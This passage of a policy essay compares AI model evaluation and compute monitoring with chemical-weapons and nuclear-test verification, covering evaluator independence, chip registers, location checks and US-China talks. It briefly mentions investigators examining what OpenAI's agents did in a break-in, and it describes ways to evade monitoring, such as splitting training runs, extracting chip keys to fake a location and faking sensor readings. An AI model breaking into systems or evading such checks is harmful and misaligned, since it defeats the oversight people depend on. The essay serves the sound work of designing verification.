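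#### Who controls the report

Giving evaluators access to a model is of little use to the public if the company can suppress their results. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it already knows control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and does not ask to approve whole reports. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

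For its 5 November report on Anthropic, METR received internal data from the company over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, under an arrangement that predates the September pledges. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). No outsider could have established that from the finished products. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

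Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is serious, and the OPCW also keeps some information from the public. But the OPCW's secretariat decides what to withhold from its laboratories' reports, whereas here the company under examination decides.

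A treaty or national law could give evaluators a right of access and let a neutral body decide on redactions. It would also have to guard against theft of the models. The OPCW can send vials of a sample to several countries, but a company would be unlikely to send out the weights of its best model, because a thief could copy and run them. Attackers have also targeted evaluators. They stole an access key for public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The laboratories would therefore probably have to test the model on the company's premises, as embedded evaluators do. Proficiency tests do not need these precautions, because they can use models that are already public.

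### Pay and independence

The OPCW's 2025 budget is about $204,000 for each of its 471 posts, and that has to cover travel, equipment and buildings as well as salaries. Experienced researchers at the leading AI companies commonly earn more than that in pay and shares. Companies also compete for whole teams. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which is over 50 times the OPCW's annual budget.

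A treaty body could avoid much of this competition by relying, like the OPCW, on laboratories that governments fund. Governments can decide what an AI institute pays its staff, and some specialists will accept less money for work they consider important. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly three-quarters of the OPCW's annual budget, and takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

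The industry can provide much larger sums. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, well above the combined budgets of the OPCW and the CTBTO. But an evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to please it. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic itself said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

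Even METR's independence is in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has criticised its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and it accepts free use of companies' models for its research. A proficiency test could not show that METR is impartial, just as the OPCW's tests cannot show that a military laboratory is. The OPCW's remedy is to send the same sample to laboratories in different countries. This is difficult for AI at present because few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

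### Keeping up with the models

An OPCW proficiency test takes about six months from samples to final grades, and a laboratory must do well in three tests to qualify. On the same schedule of two tests a year, a new AI testing laboratory would need about a year and a half. In roughly half that time, frontier models went from finding SWE-Bench Pro hard to mostly passing it. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

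Rapid AI progress is a greater problem for benchmarks than for proficiency tests. A benchmark loses its value once models can pass it or have seen the answers. The organiser of a proficiency test plants new properties in a model each time and can use the most capable public model. The grade measures whether a team can investigate an unfamiliar model, a skill that should stay useful longer than any set of questions. However, public models tend to be less capable than the companies' best, so a team could earn an A and still be unprepared for the model it has to examine next.

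The amount of evidence is growing too. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered these far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Laboratories that rely on such tools would have to use them in the proficiency test too, so that the grade covers both the people and their software.

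## Could AI computing be monitored as nuclear tests are?

Laboratories can test an AI model only if they know it exists and have access to it, so a government could avoid testing by developing a dangerous model in secret. But training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and those chips need electricity, cooling and a building. Some researchers therefore propose that governments monitor computing for large training runs, much as the CTBTO monitors the Earth for nuclear explosions.

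### What a large training run requires

The usual measure of a training run is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A rough calculation shows how much equipment that means. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip:

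10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

Ten thousand of these chips would need 29 days. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would use 14 megawatts throughout, enough to power more than 10,000 homes.

The chips are also hard to make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced ones. Inspectors can count chips, whereas anyone can copy the data and algorithms that developers also need.

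### What outsiders can and cannot see

Satellite images show large data centres and their power lines, and infrared images show the heat the centres give off. Electricity records indicate how much power a site uses, and trade data help trace its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring and trade analysis as usable already, at least for a rough picture. But none of these methods reveals what the chips are computing, which could be a new model's training, answers to customers' questions or a climate simulation.

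High power use can suggest that a training run is under way, because training draws a lot of power steadily for a long time. Some other heavy computations do too, and Ansari found no published figures on how often a monitor relying on power alone would raise a false alarm.

Software recognises AI training more accurately if it can also read network traffic and activity on the chips, which requires the operator's help. Ansari cites a result of 95 per cent accuracy, but even this would leave a monitor with many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. An operator could make the results worse by disguising the work, and Ansari found no systematic test of that.

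A government could also hide the site itself. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think searches may work for secret sites with more than 50,000 chips. That is five times as many as in the example above, so they recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead.

Tracking sales is slow even when governments cooperate. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents and Singaporean police checked its premises, but the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

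A chip's location is also a poor guide to who is using it, because companies can rent computing power abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A count of the chips inside China would not include this rented capacity. In November 2026 the United States ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users.

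### Proposals for looking inside

A monitor needs access to the data centre, or to people who work there, to learn what chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, of which three use technology built into the chips or attached to them and three rely on people. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which kinds of agreement such checks could support.

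The table combines estimates from these two reports, from Scher and Thiergart, and from Ansari. These estimates are judgements based largely on published research and interviews, because few of the tools are developed enough to test against a determined government.

| Check | What it would show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Where declared chips are | Under a year | Misses undeclared chips |
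| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Possible now | Cannot show what the chips compute |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Basic version soon; secure version needs research | A stolen key could fake the location |
| Devices attached to networks or power supplies | Whether activity fits the declared work | Several months at best, probably years | A state might fool them |
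| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | 5½ to 8 years, including wide deployment | States must trust the chip's maker |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly any violation | Possible now | Depends on who knows, and on their loyalty |

#### Counting and locating chips

The simplest way to monitor AI computing would resemble the OPCW's industry inspections. Governments would declare where their AI chips are, inspectors would visit and check a random sample, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips. Scher and Thiergart think the obstacle to this is political, not technical. The hardest part would be finding the millions of chips that companies sold before any register existed.

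Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system, with a few dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is far less than the CTBTO's budget, but it would cover only locating chips, not employing inspectors.

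The method depends on a secret key inside each chip. If someone extracts the key, another device in the declared location can answer in the chip's place while the chip works elsewhere. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist this were at least two years away. In April 2026 Ansari judged that strongly tamper-resistant versions still needed research.

A faster option is to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, separate processor that confirms their location. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the enclosure and another to produce and install it, but inspectors would first have to find the chips.

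#### Checking what the chips did

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a computation without revealing it to the other side:

1. As the chips work, monitoring hardware calculates a short code from the data and programs they use. The inspectors receive the code, which does not reveal the data. The operator cannot change the data later without producing a different code.
2. The inspectors select part of the work to check.
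3. The operator loads the original data and programs into a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and guard.
4. Software there confirms that the material matches the code, then tests whether the work followed the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the neutral centre.

The operator must then show that the computing time still unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden run. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If checks establish how 90 per cent of those hours were used, 720,000 remain unaccounted for, about a tenth of what the 10²⁵-operation run needs. Ten such sites working together could do the run in about a month, so inspectors would have to add up the unaccounted hours across a whole country.

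The monitoring hardware could be built into the chips or attached to them. Built-in features would offer the clearest view, but Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's chips contained no hidden spying devices. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in features would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely.

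Devices separate from the AI chips could record traffic between the chips or measure their power use. These devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, so two rival governments could build them together with older technology. Harack and colleagues think that focused work might produce and install them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and list unsolved problems in analysing the readings and detecting faked data. Their caution seems justified, because it takes longer to establish that a state cannot fool a device than to build it. Harack and colleagues also think that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

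Another approach would make some forbidden runs impractical instead of detecting them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. This would work less well as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. These models had up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the most advanced models.

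#### Asking the people who know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation. If each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent, and a government would choose the 20 it trusted most. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large project than a small one, and Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone.

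### How this compares with monitoring nuclear tests

Seismic waves from a North Korean nuclear test reach stations in other countries without North Korea's cooperation. A data centre's heat may be visible from space, but the evidence of what it is computing stays inside, so AI monitoring would resemble the OPCW's inspections of chemical plants more than the CTBTO's network. It would also depend on a treaty, as on-site inspections of suspected nuclear tests do. The CTBTO still cannot carry out those inspections because the test-ban treaty is not in force.

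Analysts can also detect a false seismic recording by comparing it with recordings from neighbouring stations, but no second site records a data centre's computation. The six layers are meant to compensate by checking the same claim in several ways, including chip counts, network readings and interviews. These checks are less independent than seismic stations in a dozen countries, because the host government controls the building and employs or regulates most of the people in it.

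Access also exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks) that records of chip use could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which sites support its security services. More advanced AI might later extract further secrets from stored records. The Soviet Union feared espionage when it resisted inspections in the early 1960s, but seismometers outside its borders posed much less of a risk.

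#### A threshold that keeps moving

A nuclear explosion of a given size and depth in a given rock will produce much the same seismic wave in 2046 as in 2026, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. If that compute halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years. Ten thousand H100s could then train it in under four days, and it would be far below the European Union's threshold.

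Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute leading developers use for frontier models doubled about every six months over a 13-year period, a 64-fold increase every three years. This growth puts pressure on regulators to raise their thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to 10²⁶, which would exempt models that no longer stand out. But regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the abilities that justified the rule.

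A developer can also stay under a threshold on purpose, for example by splitting a training run among several cloud providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an openly available language model, could in theory have been disguised as 58 smaller runs. A developer can also improve an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the original compute, or let a finished model reason longer about each answer, which requires no new training run.

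Decoupling is the closest equivalent in nuclear testing, but it requires an enormous cavity, and the largest recorded reduction in seismic signal is 70-fold. Algorithmic progress requires no extra effort from a violator, since developers pursue it anyway, and its gains accumulate. If it halved the computing needed each year, the total reduction would exceed 70-fold in a little over six years.

#### A lawful activity

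The treaty bans all nuclear tests, so confirming that one took place establishes a violation. Training an AI model is normally legal, and the same data centre may serve scientists, paying customers and the armed forces. Detecting a large training run would therefore not establish a violation unless an agreement had banned that run.

Daley's example of such an agreement would simplify the question. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size and allow monitoring of it. Any undeclared run above that size would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The agreement would reduce the risk of surprise, though it would not stop either country from building a dangerous model.

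AI monitoring has an advantage over nuclear test monitoring because a training run lasts for weeks, while an explosion is over in an instant. A monitor might therefore detect a run before it finishes. Daley points out, however, that detecting a run after someone has copied the finished model is too late to serve as a warning.

### Experts before a treaty

Most of these tools have never been tried against an opponent who wants to defeat them. Seismologists had a similar problem in 1958, and the Group of Scientific Experts later spent 20 years designing and testing a monitoring system. Daley wants the same kind of work done for AI before any treaty, in much shorter cycles. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists would test what each tool detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

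Daley's main reason is that he expects a vicious cycle in negotiations. A government that fears spying would restrict access, making the other side less certain of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Measurements agreed in advance would make it harder for either side to exaggerate what a tool misses or reveals. He expects this to slow the cycle without ending it.

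Mauricio Baker, the first author of the six-layer report, had compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2023. Ansari quotes Baker's conclusion that "certain preparations" would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that have been managed successfully in nuclear arms control. This is encouraging only if somebody makes the preparations. Baker and colleagues now call for research funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring tools.

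A first trial could use a public model and older chips, with 100 chips each for an American and a Chinese team. One team would spend a month on declared work and secretly add training runs on some days. The other would see only the readings from the proposed devices and try to identify those days. Then they would swap roles. The organisers would count missed runs and false alarms, and record what each team had learned about the other's legitimate work.

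A trial on a hundred chips could not prove that a method works for 10,000. But the seismologists' 1984 trial, in which they sent summaries by telex, was also much more limited than the network the treaty eventually created.

#### Objections to the idea

Daley concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading country expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting advantage, it has little reason to reveal its progress. This is a serious objection to an agreement, but a weaker one to a trial of monitoring methods. The seismologists' trials did not oblige any government to stop testing nuclear weapons, and an AI trial could use equipment that neither side considered sensitive.

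Publishing the results might also teach governments how to cheat. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could keep the most sensitive methods secret and publish only its conclusions, with their margins of uncertainty. Outsiders would then have to trust the panel, much as they have to trust the OPCW's account of its laboratories' results.

A harder problem is that built-in meters may arrive too late to be useful. Checks on chips depend on production being concentrated in a few manufacturers, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If work on the meters had started in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. The risk of delay favours starting with inspections and separate devices.

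The most sceptical view Ansari cites is that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. This would be largely right if developers could train frontier models on small, scattered groups of chips. An expert group could help determine whether they can by measuring how much efficiency a developer loses by scattering the work.

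No trial can determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on that in 1963, when they argued over whether to allow seven inspections or three.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Agreements between the United States and China so far concern communication more than monitoring. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and an AI dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November the emergency mechanism for such reports was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

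An incident channel could eventually help with verification. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would want to show that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could give that assurance. Trustworthy records of what the agent's computers had been doing would be better evidence than a denial by phone.

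Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be closer to model evaluation than to monitoring computing, but it could bring the necessary experts together.

After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Compliance would also be exceptionally hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as only slightly verifiable today, and their rating after five years of work is still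 only "limited".

A treaty on AI does not seem close. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reports.

The two countries are also on opposite sides of existing chip tracking. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which includes cooperation against smuggling. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. China would put little trust in a register run by the United States and its partners to keep chips from it. The CTBTO avoids this problem by giving every signatory the same data.

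Unofficial contacts have gone further on verification. Chinese and Western scientists stressed the need for it at a meeting in Venice in 2024. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by scholars from China and the West on what the United States and China could check together and the limits of doing so. A joint trial would be a much bigger step, because it would need chips, a site and permission from both governments.
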